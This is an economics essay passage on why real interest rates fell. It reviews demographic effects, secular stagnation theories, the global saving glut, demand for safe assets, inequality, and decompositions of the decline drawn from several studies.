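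Their account of the past is hard to reconcile with Lunsford and West's results. In standard models, a large increase in the number of workers makes capital scarcer and raises its return. Real rates could have fallen only if the new workers' saving, or something else, outweighed their need for capital. But the episode is also a reason for caution about the correlation between US real rates and hours growth, because the world's labour supply was growing rapidly while US real rates fell.

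Auclert and colleagues agree that ageing will reduce saving. They expect it to lower net private saving by 1.7% of GDP in the United States and 8.9% in India by 2100. They argue that investment will fall by even more, because an economy with a slowly growing workforce needs less new capital.

For example, suppose wealth is four times GDP and the economy grows by 3% a year. Keeping wealth at four times GDP takes net saving of 12% of GDP. If slower population growth reduces economic growth to 2%, it takes only 8%. Now suppose ageing also reduces the saving people want to do from 12% to 10% of GDP. Desired saving is still two points more than the economy needs at the old return, so the return has to fall.

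Low saving does not necessarily mean high real rates. Rachel (2025) points out that the neutral rate fell while the ratio of wealth to GDP doubled and both net saving and net investment were subdued.

The effect of aging on real rates depends a lot on whether old people sell their assets. In the survey data they sell them slowly, perhaps because they want to leave money to their children or fear large medical bills. As their numbers grow, so does the amount of wealth people want to hold. Auclert and colleagues find that this effect levels off in the United States late in the century but does not reverse.

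Labour-saving investment is a better reason to expect higher rates. In Auclert and colleagues' model, firms use more capital per worker as the population ages, but only because the lower real rate makes capital cheaper. They also cite a model by Benjamin Moll and co-authors in which automation raises real rates. If scarce labour led to enough automation, real rates could rise, as Goodhart and Pradhan predict, but better technology would be part of the cause.

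Government debt could also reverse the result. Auclert and colleagues' main estimates hold debt constant relative to GDP, but governments may borrow to pay for pensions and health care. The new bonds would absorb some of the extra demand for assets, and Auclert and colleagues acknowledge that enough borrowing could cancel the fall in returns. Their figures imply that debt would have to rise by roughly one and a half times world GDP by 2100 to offset the whole effect.

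History offers little guidance on whether ageing raises or lowers real rates. Since 1890, US real rates have tended to be higher when a larger share of the population was under 20 or over 64, as Goodhart and Pradhan's argument suggests. But most of those dependants were children, and since 1950 the correlation has been close to zero. In *Demographics and Real Interest Rates Across Countries and Over Time*, Carvalho, Ferrero and colleagues (2025) combine a model with data from many countries and expect demographic change to keep pushing real rates down. Judging by saving and investment alone, the case for lower rates is stronger than the case for higher ones, but a forecast of lower bond yields also assumes that governments will not borrow heavily.

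### When population drives both growth and real rates

In Gagnon and colleagues' main model, GDP growth and the real rate both fall by about 1.25 percentage points between 1980 and 2015, although technology does not change. An economist who compared the start and end of that period would find a slope of 1, as the Ramsey rule predicts with σ = 1, but that slope would not measure how real rates respond to productivity growth.

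The same problem affects much of the evidence that links real rates to total GDP. Slower workforce growth may explain some of the link that Holston, Laubach and Williams estimate between trend growth and the neutral rate. Australia, whose fast growth and high real rate produced much of the correlation among rich countries, also had a rapidly growing population. Forecasts of total GDP, such as those in Chow and colleagues' study, are higher for countries with fast-growing populations.

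Suppose that the real rate equals 1% plus the growth of hours, and that productivity growth has no effect on it:

| Decade | Growth in hours | Growth in output per hour | GDP growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| D | 0% | 4% | 4% | 1% |

In decades A to C, the real rate rises one percentage point for each point of GDP growth, and growth explains all of the variation in the rate. An investor who relied on that record and foresaw the technological boom of decade D would expect a real rate of 3%. But the rate would stay at 1%, so anyone looking for the boom in bond yields would miss it.

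Population change can also hide an effect of productivity growth on real rates. If each point of growth in productivity or hours worked added a point to the real rate, the rate would not change when productivity growth rose by two points and hours growth fell by two points. GDP growth would not change either, so data on GDP growth and real rates would not show that productivity had accelerated.

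## Did slower growth cause the fall in real rates before 2020?

Slower growth probably lowered real rates before 2020, but it was not the main cause. Studies that divide the fall among its causes attribute 1 to 1.8 percentage points to slower growth, out of a total of 3.2 to 4.5 points. These estimates assume that real rates fall by at least 1 point for each point that growth slows. If rates instead fall by about 0.5 points, which is close to what the cross-country data show, slower growth would account for only about half a point of the total.

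Much of the debate has been about secular (long-lasting) stagnation, the hypothesis that people persistently want to save more than firms want to invest, so that full employment requires a very low real rate. Economists use the term for at least three arguments, and they disagree about whether slow growth is a cause or a result of the problem.

### Hansen, Gordon and Summers

The American economist Alvin Hansen made the original argument in a 1938 lecture, published in 1939. The United States had fallen back into recession in 1937, before it had fully recovered from the Great Depression. According to Rachel and Smith (2015), in *Secular drivers of the global real interest rate*, Hansen thought that a surge of credit and federal spending had driven the short recovery, and that once these ran out, there was too little investment to keep people employed.

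Hansen thought the underlying problem was slowing population growth, which he estimated had halved since the late nineteenth century. A growing population needs new houses, railways and factories. Hansen calculated that population growth had accounted for about 40% of capital formation in western Europe in the late nineteenth century and about 60% in the United States, as quoted in Singh's *Larry Summers isn't worried about secular stagnation anymore*. Faster innovation could have made up for the lost investment, but Hansen believed that innovation was slowing too.

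In this version, slow growth causes low rates. With fewer profitable investments available, savers have to accept a lower return, and if the rate cannot fall far enough, unemployment persists. Hansen's forecast was badly wrong because population and productivity growth both sped up after the Second World War, with the baby boom and a wave of new technology. Its failure is therefore little evidence about whether slow growth lowers rates.

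Robert Gordon, an economist who studies the history of American growth, also attributes low rates to slow growth. In his account, growth is slow because of limits on what the economy can produce, which can happen without unemployment. Gordon argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870 cannot be repeated. Travel, for example, went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet, and he sees no comparable gain left to make. American productivity grew quickly from 1920 to 1970, but since then it has grown quickly only during the computer and internet boom around 2000. Gordon expects a levelling-off in education, rising inequality and public debt to slow growth further.

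Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived Hansen's term in 2013. In his version, weak demand causes both low rates and slow growth. Desired saving has outgrown desired investment, partly because inequality has shifted income to people who save a larger share of it, and partly because equipment has become cheaper, so firms need to spend less on it. The real rate needed to balance the two may be well below zero. But nominal rates cannot fall far below zero, so with inflation at 2% the real rate cannot fall much below −2%. If that is still too high, output falls short of what the economy could produce. Years of weak sales may then discourage investment and reduce the economy's capacity. Summers argues that bubbles in internet shares and housing hid the problem before 2008.

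The versions overlap, because Summers also lists slower population growth among the causes of weak investment. A correlation between slow growth and low real rates fits all three, but inflation helps somewhat in choosing between them. If growth in the economy's capacity had slowed while growth in demand had not, inflation should have risen. In most rich countries it stayed below target for much of the 2010s, so weak demand was probably at least part of the explanation in those years.

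### Can real rates stay below zero for good?

The Ramsey rule makes a permanently negative real rate hard to explain. With impatience of 1% and no growth, the real rate is 1%. It could stay below zero only if consumption per person shrank every year.

Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins (2019), in *A Model of Secular Stagnation*, avoid this problem with a model in which people of different ages borrow from and lend to one another. Young households borrow, middle-aged households save for retirement, and old households spend their savings. The real rate settles where desired lending equals desired borrowing, and impatience alone no longer sets a minimum for it. If savers want to lend a lot and few people want to borrow, the rate can stay negative indefinitely.

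In a 2016 draft, Eggertsson and colleagues list low productivity growth as one of six slow-moving forces that can produce this result. The others are low population growth, longer lives, cheaper capital goods, rising inequality and households paying down debt.

The full version of the model follows people through 56 periods of adult life. With standard settings for the United States, it gives a neutral rate between −1.5% and −2%, which is close to the lowest real rate a central bank can reach with inflation at 2%. Suppose the neutral rate is −1.5% and a recession lowers inflation to 1%. The central bank can then lower the real rate only to about −1%, half a percentage point above the neutral rate. Demand stays weak, and if inflation falls further, the real rate rises and makes the slump worse. In older models the neutral rate eventually recovers and ends the slump, but in this model it may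 never recover.

The model combines Hansen's argument with Summers's. Slow growth helps lower the neutral rate, and demand then falls short because the central bank can cut its interest rate only so far.

Eggertsson and colleagues' model shows that a permanently low rate is possible, but not that it happened, as Eggertsson points out in a published comment on Rachel and Summers (2019), *On Secular Stagnation in the Industrialized World*. Models of this kind have so many free parameters that their results depend heavily on the assumptions, and a temporary fall caused by the financial crisis could also fit the data. The Holston–Laubach–Williams estimate for the United States in 2019 was about 1%, at least 2.5 percentage points above the model's range.

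### Temporary headwinds

Hamilton and colleagues argued in 2015 that supporters of the secular stagnation hypothesis had mistaken a slow recovery for a permanent condition. After 2008 the United States had too many unsold houses, households and banks were paying down their debts, and governments were cutting their budgets. These problems were serious but temporary, and once they had eased, by early 2014, American growth rose well above its potential rate. Hamilton and colleagues also found little evidence of stagnation before 2008.

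They expected real rates to recover. From their reading of American history, they put the equilibrium rate between 1% and 2%, while their statistical model predicted that real rates would settle at about 0.5% within three years. They thought forecasts of another decade of real rates at or below zero were unwarranted.

By 2019 both sides had been partly right. The American economy had returned to full employment, as Hamilton and colleagues expected, but the neutral rate still seemed to be below 1%. In November 2018 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, described the federal funds rate, then between 2% and 2.25%, as just below the range of estimates of the neutral rate. Rachel and Summers take this to mean a real neutral rate of about 0.5%, which matches Hamilton and colleagues' statistical forecast but is well below their historical one. Rachel and Summers also point out that the United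 States needed large budget deficits to reach full employment.

The timing of the fall is a bigger problem for the temporary-headwinds argument. Rachel and Summers estimate that the neutral rate in advanced economies fell by 3.2 percentage points between 1970 and 2017, and that 2.7 of those points came before the end of 2008. Real rates in 2019 were also close to the level implied by their pre-crisis trend. The headwinds may explain why the recovery was slow, but they cannot explain most of the decline in rates, because it happened before they began.

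After the pandemic, Summers said in an interview with Singh that stagnation was "not the right paradigm now" and guessed that it had been a phase. He cited very large government stimulus and new demand for investment in green energy, more resilient supply chains and, in the future, computing and energy for AI. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, disagreed. He expected the higher rates to be temporary and the long decline to resume.

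The change of view counts against the idea that low rates were permanent. But it is consistent with Summers's explanation for the low rates, because more government borrowing and investment should raise real rates if excess saving had been holding them down. The reversal is harder to explain with Gordon's version, since estimates of American trend growth were no higher in 2023 than in 2019.

### Dividing the fall among its causes

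The table gives two studies' estimates of how much each cause changed real rates, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A minus sign means the cause lowered real rates, and a dash means the study has no separate estimate for it.

| | Rachel and Smith | Rachel and Summers |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | World | Advanced economies |
| Period | 1980s to 2015 | 1970 to 2017 |
| **Slower growth** | **−100** | **−180** |
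| Population and ageing | −90 | −180 |
| Inequality | −45 | −70 |
| Saving by emerging-market governments | −25 | – |
| Cheaper capital goods | −50 | – |
| Less public investment | −20 | – |
| Wider gap between safe rates and the return on capital | −70 | – |
| Interactions between causes | – | −110 |
| Government debt | – | +120 |
| Public pensions and health care for the old | – | +230 |
| Unexplained | −50 | −130 |
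| **Total change** | **−450** | **−320** |

The first line measures slightly different things in the two columns. Rachel and Smith's figure includes a small effect of slower labour force growth, while Rachel and Summers's covers only productivity. Rachel and Summers include slower population growth in the second line, where it accounts for 60 of the 180 points. Adding those 60 points to their productivity figure would raise the contribution of growth to 240.

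In their IMF chapter, Barrett and colleagues also attribute the fall in real rates in most rich countries mainly to slower productivity growth and demographic change, with a smaller role for inequality.

Łukasz Rachel co-wrote both studies, so the two columns are less independent than estimates from two separate teams would be. The other lines are also uncertain. For example, to convert a change in desired saving into a change in the real rate, Rachel and Smith use an elasticity of saving to interest rates. They take the average of ten older estimates, which range from 0 to 1.8.

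### Where the growth figures come from

Each study either multiplied a slowdown in growth by a slope taken from theory or did something close to that inside a larger model, so neither measured the effect of growth on real rates.

Rachel and Smith attribute little or none of the fall in real rates before 2008 to growth, because most of the slowdown in world growth had not yet happened. Growth averaged between 3% and 4% a year from the 1980s until the financial crisis, with no downward trend. The labour force grew more slowly, which took about 0.8 percentage points off annual growth, but poorer countries, especially in Asia, caught up faster, which added about one point.

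Their estimate of 100 basis points is based on growth expectations after the crisis. They judge that world growth could slow by up to one percentage point over the following decade or so, similar to the cuts forecasters had made to their medium-term projections since 2008. Half a point would come from slower growth in the labour force and half from weaker productivity growth in the most advanced economies.

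For productivity, they use a slope of between 1 and 2. The upper end comes from the Ramsey rule with σ = 0.5, roughly the average that Havranek and co-authors found in 169 studies. For the labour force they use a slope of between 0 and 0.5, because many models give population growth no effect on real rates at all:

productivity: 0.5 × (1 to 2) = 50 to 100 basis points

labour force: 0.5 × (0 to 0.5) = 0 to 25 basis points

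The same slopes imply that growth should have raised real rates by between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points from 1980 to 2015. Catch-up and growth at the frontier together added 0.8 points a year to world growth and the labour force subtracted 0.8, but productivity has the larger slope. Rachel and Smith mention in a footnote that growth may have raised rates.

Rachel and Summers get a larger figure partly because they look only at advanced economies, where productivity growth did slow, from about 2% to 1% a year in the early 1980s and again in the mid-2000s. They put this slowdown into a model in which workers save for retirement, again with σ = 0.5. With that σ, the Ramsey rule would give a slope of 2, so the 180 basis points correspond to a slowdown of about 0.9 percentage points.

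Where capital moves freely, though, the relevant growth rate is the world's, which did not slow before 2008. Rachel and Summers treat the advanced economies as one closed economy because their combined borrowing from the rest of the world stayed small, fluctuating by less than 1.5% of GDP over four decades. This simplification is reasonable, but real rates also fell in emerging economies, including fast-growing ones. The timing also fits the slower-growth explanation poorly, because productivity growth in advanced economies first halved in the early 1980s, when real rates were near their peak, although tight monetary policy was keeping them high.

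In the same paper, Rachel and Summers also apply the Laubach–Williams model to the advanced economies as a group, with the slope fixed at 1. Trend growth falls by only about one percentage point, mostly during the financial crisis. Slower growth would then account for about 100 basis points of the decline in real rates instead of 180, and they conclude that most of the decline had other causes.

Rachel and Summers also doubt that the link between growth and real rates is as strong as their retirement model implies. In 1991 Summers and Christopher Carroll found that households whose incomes rise more steeply tend to save more, though the theory predicts they should save less. In different countries, real rates have typically fallen when growth has accelerated. Rachel and Summers urge considerable caution about the effect of productivity on the neutral rate and see low rates mainly as a sign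 of weak demand.

### How much depends on the slope?

The assumed slope matters as much as the size of the slowdown. In the cross-country data, slope estimates based on changes in growth forecasts averaged about 0.5. The next table keeps each estimate of the slowdown and changes only the slope. It includes Holston and colleagues' estimate for the United States from 1990 to 2019, in which the slope was estimated from the data rather than assumed.

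| Estimate | Slowdown | Original slope | Original effect | Effect with slope 1 | Effect with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel and Smith, world | 1 point (expected) | About 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Rachel and Summers, retirement model | About 0.9 points | About 2 | 180 | 90 | 45 |
| Rachel and Summers, Laubach–Williams model | About 1 point | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Holston and colleagues, United States | 1.1 points | 1.14 | 130 | 110 | 55 |

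Slower growth explains about 20% to 40% of the fall in each case if the slope is 1, and about 10% to 20% if it is 0.5. The figures for the retirement model are approximate because its effects are not strictly proportional.

The slope of 0.5 is also uncertain, and may be too small. But the slope would have to be around 3 or 4 for a one-point slowdown to explain the whole fall, and none of the cross-country estimates is higher than 1.

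A lower slope also leaves more of the fall in real rates unexplained. Rachel and Summers already leave about 130 basis points unexplained, and a slope of 0.5 would roughly double that. Some of the unexplained fall might be due to causes they omit, such as the growing market power of large companies and the falling price of capital goods.

### The decline that government policy hid

Between the early 1970s and 2017, net public debt in the advanced economies rose from 18% to 68% of GDP. Spending on public pensions rose from about 4% to 7% of GDP, and public spending on health care for the old rose from about 2% to 5%. Rachel and Summers argue that these policy changes raised real rates, so private-sector forces alone would have lowered rates by far more than the 3.2 points observed.

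Earlier studies suggest that real rates rise by about 3.5 basis points for each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP. By this rough calculation, a 50-point increase in the debt ratio would have raised real rates by about 175 basis points.

Public pensions reduce saving in two ways. Workers who expect a pension save less, by perhaps 30 cents for each dollar of benefits. The taxes that pay for pensions move money from workers to retirees, who spend more of each extra dollar. Rachel and Summers estimate that each of these effects reduced desired saving by about 1% of GDP. The real rate would have had to rise by 0.5 to 1 percentage point to bring saving and investment back into balance.

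They then put the actual paths of debt, pensions and health spending into two models. In the retirement model, these policies raise the real rate by 3.2 percentage points. In the other model, households hold government bonds as a cushion against losing income. More debt makes that cushion easier to obtain, which adds another 0.4 points:

private decline = observed decline + effect of policy = 3.2 + 3.6 ≈ 7 percentage points

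Private saving and investment barely changed as shares of GDP over these decades, but this doesn't rule out a large rise in desired saving relative to desired investment, because the falling real rate itself discouraged saving and encouraged investment. Rachel and Summers calculate that if real rates had stayed at their 1980s level, the private sector's desired saving would have exceeded its desired investment by between 9% and 14% of GDP. Rachel (2025) later observed that wealth doubled relative to GDP while net saving stayed subdued, which fits this account.

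The direction of the policy effect is more certain than its size. If households saved enough to cover the future taxes that government debt implies, the debt would not affect real rates. Rachel and Summers reject this, with good reason, because many people cannot borrow freely and no one lives long enough to pay all the future taxes. But estimates for advanced economies range from 1 to 6 basis points per point of debt, which implies that the extra debt raised real rates by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. About two thirds of the policy effect in their models comes from pensions and health care, for which they have less direct evidence. If the true policy effect were half as large, the private decline would be about 5 points.

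Governments also borrowed partly because private demand was weak, and they would probably have borrowed less if private saving had not risen. The seven-point decline therefore reflects private behaviour under policies that governments might never have kept.

Rachel and Summers attribute 180 basis points of the decline to slower growth, which is 56% of the observed fall but only 26% of the private decline. Government policy was raising real rates while growth was slowing, so comparisons over time understate the slope between growth and real rates. Demographic change and inequality were lowering real rates over the same period, which makes the estimated slope too large. In Rachel and Summers's estimates, policy added about 350 basis points and demographic change and inequality subtracted about 250, so the two biases partly cancel.

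## How far did saving gluts and demand for safe assets lower real rates?

Growing demand for safe assets probably lowered the real yield on US government bonds by 0.7 to 1 percentage point from 1998 to 2016, more than slower growth did. Foreign saving and rising inequality also lowered returns, though by how much is less certain. Returns on other investments fell much less than government yields, and by some measures they rose.

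### The global saving glut

In 2004 the United States was borrowing from abroad at an annual rate of $635 billion, about 5.5% of GDP, yet its long-term real rates were low. Bernanke (2005), in *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, argued that much of the borrowing was caused by conditions abroad, where people and governments wanted to save more than they could profitably invest at home. Many economists instead blamed Americans' failure to save, but a country that needs more foreign money should have to offer higher interest rates to attract it.

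A country's current account balance is its saving minus its investment, so a country with a surplus lends to the rest of the world. Bernanke's figures show who started lending:

| Current account, billions of dollars | 1996 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −120 | −531 | −410 |
| Other industrial countries | +166 | +188 | +22 |
| Developing countries | −88 | +205 | +293 |
| Statistical discrepancy | +41 | +137 | +96 |

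Between 1994 and 2002, financial crises hit Mexico, East Asia, Russia, Brazil and Argentina. Foreign lenders pulled their money out, currencies collapsed and recessions followed. Governments there then built up foreign currency reserves to protect themselves, selling bonds to their own citizens and spending the proceeds on US Treasury securities and other foreign assets. China, which had escaped the worst of the Asian crisis, did the same. Buying dollars also kept these countries' currencies cheap and their exports competitive. Oil exporters' surpluses grew as the oil price rose, and ageing rich countries such as Germany and Japan were already saving heavily for retirement.

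In Bernanke's account, the foreign money first went into the American share boom. Higher share prices made households feel richer, so they saved less and imported more. After share prices fell in 2000, firms wanted to invest less while desired saving stayed high, so the real interest rate had to fall to balance the two. Because the dollar is the main reserve currency, much of the foreign saving went into Treasury securities, and the effect on US rates may have been especially large.

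The federal budget cannot fully explain the growth of the US current account deficit, which rose by about $300 billion between 1996 and 2000, while the budget was in surplus.

The episode also fits badly with a simple link between growth and real rates. People in fast-growing countries should want to borrow against their future income, which would push world rates up. Emerging Asia was growing quickly in these years, but it became a lender.

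### Did banks matter more than savers?

Current accounts record only net flows, which can leave out a lot of lending. If a European bank borrows $100 billion from American money-market funds and spends it on American mortgage securities, the two flows cancel and neither country's current account changes, but American home buyers can borrow more easily. VoxEU's *Global savings glut or global banking glut* describes European banks doing this on a large scale before 2008.

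Borio and Disyatat (2011), in *Global imbalances and the financial crisis*, object more broadly that banks create credit when they lend, without needing anyone to save first. They conjecture that the main cause of the 2008 crisis was a monetary and financial system that failed to restrain booms in credit and asset prices. They call this failure "excess elasticity" to distinguish it from excess saving.

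Competition among banks to lend and loose monetary policy explain the credit boom well, but they explain the long fall in Treasury yields less well. When banks compete to lend to home buyers, mortgage rates should fall relative to Treasury yields. After 2008, banks cut back their lending, yet real Treasury yields fell further. Loose monetary policy may well have held short-term rates down for a few years after 2001, but most economists doubt that a central bank can do this for decades.

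Estimates of how much the saving glut lowered real rates are harder to defend than the claim that it lowered them. Current accounts reflect how much countries actually saved and invested, while the theory is about how much they wanted to save and invest, as Bernanke acknowledges. Rachel and Smith attribute only 25 basis points of the fall in world real rates to saving by emerging-market governments.

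### The shortage of safe assets

Reserve managers in Beijing or Seoul wanted American assets that would hold their value in a crisis and that they could sell at once. Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas have argued in several papers that the world was short of such assets. Emerging economies' wealth was growing faster than their ability to create investments that savers trusted, because that ability depends on reliable courts, governments and banks. Their savers therefore competed for the safe assets of a few rich countries.

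Del Negro, Giannone and colleagues (2017), in *Safety, Liquidity, and the Natural Rate of Interest*, connect this argument to events of the period. The Asian crisis sent savings into central banks, which prefer safe assets. The fall in technology shares in 2000 made other investors more cautious. During the housing boom, Wall Street met some of the demand with mortgage securities that looked safe. The 2008 crisis revealed that these securities were risky, so the supply of safe assets shrank just as demand for them jumped.

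A general saving glut should lower the returns on all assets, while a shortage of safe assets should lower government bond yields relative to the returns on other assets, a gap that economists can measure.

### How a convenience yield changes the Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule gives the return people require for postponing consumption. If a government bond has a further use, for example as collateral or as a reserve that its owner can sell in any market conditions, investors will accept less than that return. The amount they give up is the convenience yield:

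real yield on government bonds = ρ + g/σ − convenience yield

With impatience of 1%, σ = 1 and expected growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 3%. If Treasuries carry a convenience yield of 0.7%, close to the historical average that Del Negro and colleagues cite, the government pays 2.3%. If the convenience yield rises to 1.7%, the government pays 1.3%. An economist who ignored the convenience yield would conclude that investors had cut their growth forecasts by one percentage point, even though those forecasts had not changed.

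Del Negro and colleagues estimate the convenience yield by comparing Treasuries with corporate bonds. Bonds with the top rating, Aaa, almost never default but are harder to sell than Treasuries, so the difference in yield measures the value of liquidity. Baa bonds, rated several steps lower, are also less safe, so the difference between Baa and Aaa yields measures the value of safety. A statistical model separates lasting trends in these differences from temporary movements. The table shows its results for 1998 to 2016 and those of a structural model of the US economy. A dash means the version has no separate estimate for growth.

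| Version | Fall in the trend real rate | Due to convenience yield | Due to slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries and Baa bonds | 1.27 points | 0.93 | – |
| Safety and liquidity separately | 1.30 points | 0.97 | – |
| With consumption growth | 1.40 points | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| With productivity growth | 1.61 points | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Structural model | 1.05 points | 0.66 | – |

In the second version, safety and liquidity each account for about half of the rise in the convenience yield. Growth accounts for 40% to 45% of the fall in the real rate in the versions that include it, but this estimate is much less precise than the one for the convenience yield. Even the 68% interval for consumption growth runs from 0.13 to 0.98 points, while the 95% interval for the convenience yield in the same version runs from 0.36 to 1.20. Del Negro and colleagues had tried to avoid biasing the results against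 growth by letting its trend vary four times as much as those of safety and liquidity in their starting assumptions.

The main weakness of this evidence is that corporate bonds may also yield more than Treasuries because investors worry about default. Del Negro and colleagues find no long-run trend in actual defaults, and their results are stronger when they allow for one. But investors may have started to demand more compensation for the same chance of default, which would change the price of risk rather than the convenience of Treasuries. The distinction matters little for judging growth expectations, because in both cases the government yield fell for a reason unrelated to growth.

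The problem is probably smaller for inflation-linked bonds than for ordinary Treasuries, because linked bonds are harder to sell and so give their owners less of the liquidity benefit. Del Negro and colleagues cite research in which an ordinary Treasury bond sometimes cost over $20 more, per $100 of face value, than a linked bond combined with contracts that gave exactly the same payments. A rising value of liquidity should therefore have lowered linked yields less than ordinary ones, while a rising value of safety would have lowered both.

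### Returns on capital did not fall with safe rates

If slower growth had been the main reason for low rates, the return on factories, offices and equipment should have fallen too. Farhi and Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, compare American averages for two periods:

| | 1984–2000 | 2001–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year real rate | 2.79% | −0.35% | −3.14 |
| Ten-year real rate | 3.94% | 1.06% | −2.88 |
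| Pre-tax return on all private capital | 6.10% | 7.24% | +1.14 |
| Pre-tax return on business capital | 8.59% | 10.46% | +1.87 |
| Growth in output per worker | 1.80% | 1.22% | −0.58 |

A rise in saving alone also fails to match the data. In Farhi and Gourio's model, it would have lowered the return on capital by almost two percentage points and raised the price-dividend ratio from 42 to about 73, but the actual ratio rose only to 50.

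Market power can keep the measured return on capital high. A firm with little competition can charge well above its costs, and the national accounts count the resulting profit as income from capital, even though buying another machine would not add to that profit. Greater fear of a deep recession also widens the gap between the return on capital and safe interest rates, because investors then want a higher return on shares and accept a lower one on safe bonds. Farhi and Gourio separate these causes by requiring their model to match several facts at once, including share prices, investment and workers' share of income.

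In one model, greater risk accounts for 1.62 points of the 3.14-point fall in the safe rate, and more saving accounts for 1.22 points. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.19 points, and a slower decline in the price of capital goods for 0.10. Market power has no effect on the safe rate in the model, but it explains about half of the four-point rise in the gap between the safe rate and the return on capital, and risk explains nearly all the rest.

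The estimated contribution of growth is small mainly because productivity growth slowed by only about 0.3 percentage points between the two periods. In the model, each point of slower productivity growth lowers the safe rate by about 0.7 points, which is close to the slopes in the cross-country data. Even if that effect were twice as large, slower growth would explain less than 0.4 points of the fall in the safe rate.

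The risk figure is less certain because Farhi and Gourio infer risk from share prices. When they leave risk out of the model, market power has to explain the whole gap, which requires an average markup over cost of 33% instead of 15%. When they leave out both risk and market power, the gap requires a liquidity premium of more than 10%, which they reasonably consider implausible. They also test whether the national accounts miss intangible capital such as software and brands, which would make returns on measured capital look too high. Allowing for this reduces the role of market power but not that of risk.

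Del Negro and colleagues' estimate of the convenience yield's effect overlaps with Farhi and Gourio's estimate of the effect of risk, so adding the two would count some of the same demand for safety twice. Both teams attribute most of the fall in safe rates since the late 1990s to something other than slower growth.

Under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, the fall in the one-year real rate implies that expected growth fell by 3.1 percentage points, but growth in output per worker fell by only 0.6 points. The required return on shares, which fell by about one point in Farhi and Gourio's model, would have been a better guide to growth. The measured return on capital would have been a worse guide than the one-year rate, because it implied that growth had risen.

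### The saving glut of the rich

Some of the extra saving came from inside the United States, in what Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi call the saving glut of the rich. Households with high lifetime incomes own more wealth for each dollar they earn, so total demand for assets rises when they receive a larger share of national income.

*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a long-running American household survey that households with 10% more lifetime income have about 16% more wealth. By that estimate, if a household earning $50,000 a year has wealth of twice its income, one earning $200,000 has about 4.6 times its income. Moving $10,000 of yearly income from the first kind of household to the second would eventually raise the total wealth households want to hold by about $26,000.

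Mian, Straub and Sufi argue that inequality has lowered real rates more than ageing has. They compare how much each group saves in a year, while Auclert and colleagues, who include Straub, compare how much wealth each group owns. Ageing has a larger effect when measured by wealth, because retirees save little but sell their assets slowly.

By this method, inequality lowered returns by 0.92 percentage points between 1950 and 2024, and ageing and slower population growth lowered them by 1.55 points. The estimate for inequality agrees with Mian, Straub and Sufi's work, but here the demographic effect is larger. Measuring wealth rather than saving seems better for the long run, because low saving can go with high wealth.

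Income inequality has grown since the 1970s, but it had little effect on returns until the 1990s, when the high earners of the more unequal generations reached middle age and began to accumulate wealth. The effect is still growing, although inequality among young workers has been fairly stable since the early 2000s.

### Asset supply and demand since 1950

In the 2021 study of ageing, returns adjust until the supply of assets equals demand. Auclert and colleagues extend this method to every major influence on US returns. Supply consists of government debt, physical capital and the market value of firms' future profits. Demand is the wealth American households want to hold, plus the net amount foreigners want to hold in the United States.

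Between 1950 and 2024 the average return on all these assets fell from 6.5% to 4.2%, while their value rose from 371% to 637% of GDP. Extra supply alone would have raised the return, so demand must have grown faster. To work out how much faster, Auclert and colleagues estimate that a one-point fall in the return raises supply by about 20% and lowers demand by about 8%. If the return had stayed at 6.5%, demand would have grown by 388% of GDP and supply by only 31%. Expressed in logarithms, these shifts are 72% and 8%:

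change in the return = (8 − 72) / (20 + 8) ≈ −2.3 percentage points

They then estimate how far each cause shifted supply and demand. The table gives the effects on the average return in basis points:

| Cause | Through demand | Through supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and slower population growth | −109 | −47 | −155 |
| Slower productivity growth | −67 | −58 | −125 |
| Inequality | −92 | – | −92 |
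| Foreign demand | −71 | – | −71 |
| Government debt | – | +16 | +16 |
| Higher risk premium | – | +31 | +31 |
| Social Security | +54 | – | +54 |
| Profits, rents, labour share and capital intensity | +36 | +112 | +148 |
| Taxes | +11 | −7 | +4 |
| Unexplained | −20 | −18 | −38 |
| **Total** | **−258** | **+29** | **−229** |

Government debt has a small effect partly because the comparison starts in 1950, when US debt was still high after the Second World War. Debt rose only from 73% to 96% of GDP over the whole period.

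The figure for foreign demand is another measure of Bernanke's saving glut, so the same dispute about causes applies to it. Auclert and colleagues treat all net foreign investment in the United States as a shift in foreign demand. If American borrowing attracted some of that money, the glut lowered returns by less than 71 basis points.

Higher profits raise returns in this method because they increase the value of shares, which gives savers more assets to buy. Some earlier models leave this out and find instead that market power lowers real rates.

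The total describes the average return on all assets, of which government bonds make up about a ninth. The real yield on government bonds was higher in 2024 (1.2%) than in 1950 (0%), when the Federal Reserve was still capping yields. The results are therefore poor evidence of how much each cause changed Treasury yields.

Auclert and colleagues also seem to contradict Farhi and Gourio, who find that the return on capital rose. The results differ because Farhi and Gourio divide profits by what the capital cost, while Auclert and colleagues divide them by the market value of assets. Suppose a machine that cost $100 earns $8 a year, and the firm's shares rise in value from $100 to $160. The return on the machine's cost is still 8%, but someone who buys the shares now gets only 5%.

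### Does faster growth reduce saving?

Slower productivity growth lowered the return by 125 basis points, the second-largest effect among the causes of the decline, and roughly half of this came through the supply of assets. When investors expect profits to grow more slowly, shares are worth less, so savers have fewer assets to buy and bid the return down.

The effect of growth on demand for assets depends on whose income grows. In the Ramsey rule, people save less when they expect their own incomes to rise faster. Auclert and colleagues assume instead that faster growth makes each generation richer than the one before but doesn't make anyone's pay rise faster during a career, so nobody has a reason to save a smaller share of income. Faster growth still reduces wealth relative to GDP, because it gives a larger share of total income to the young, who have had little time to save.

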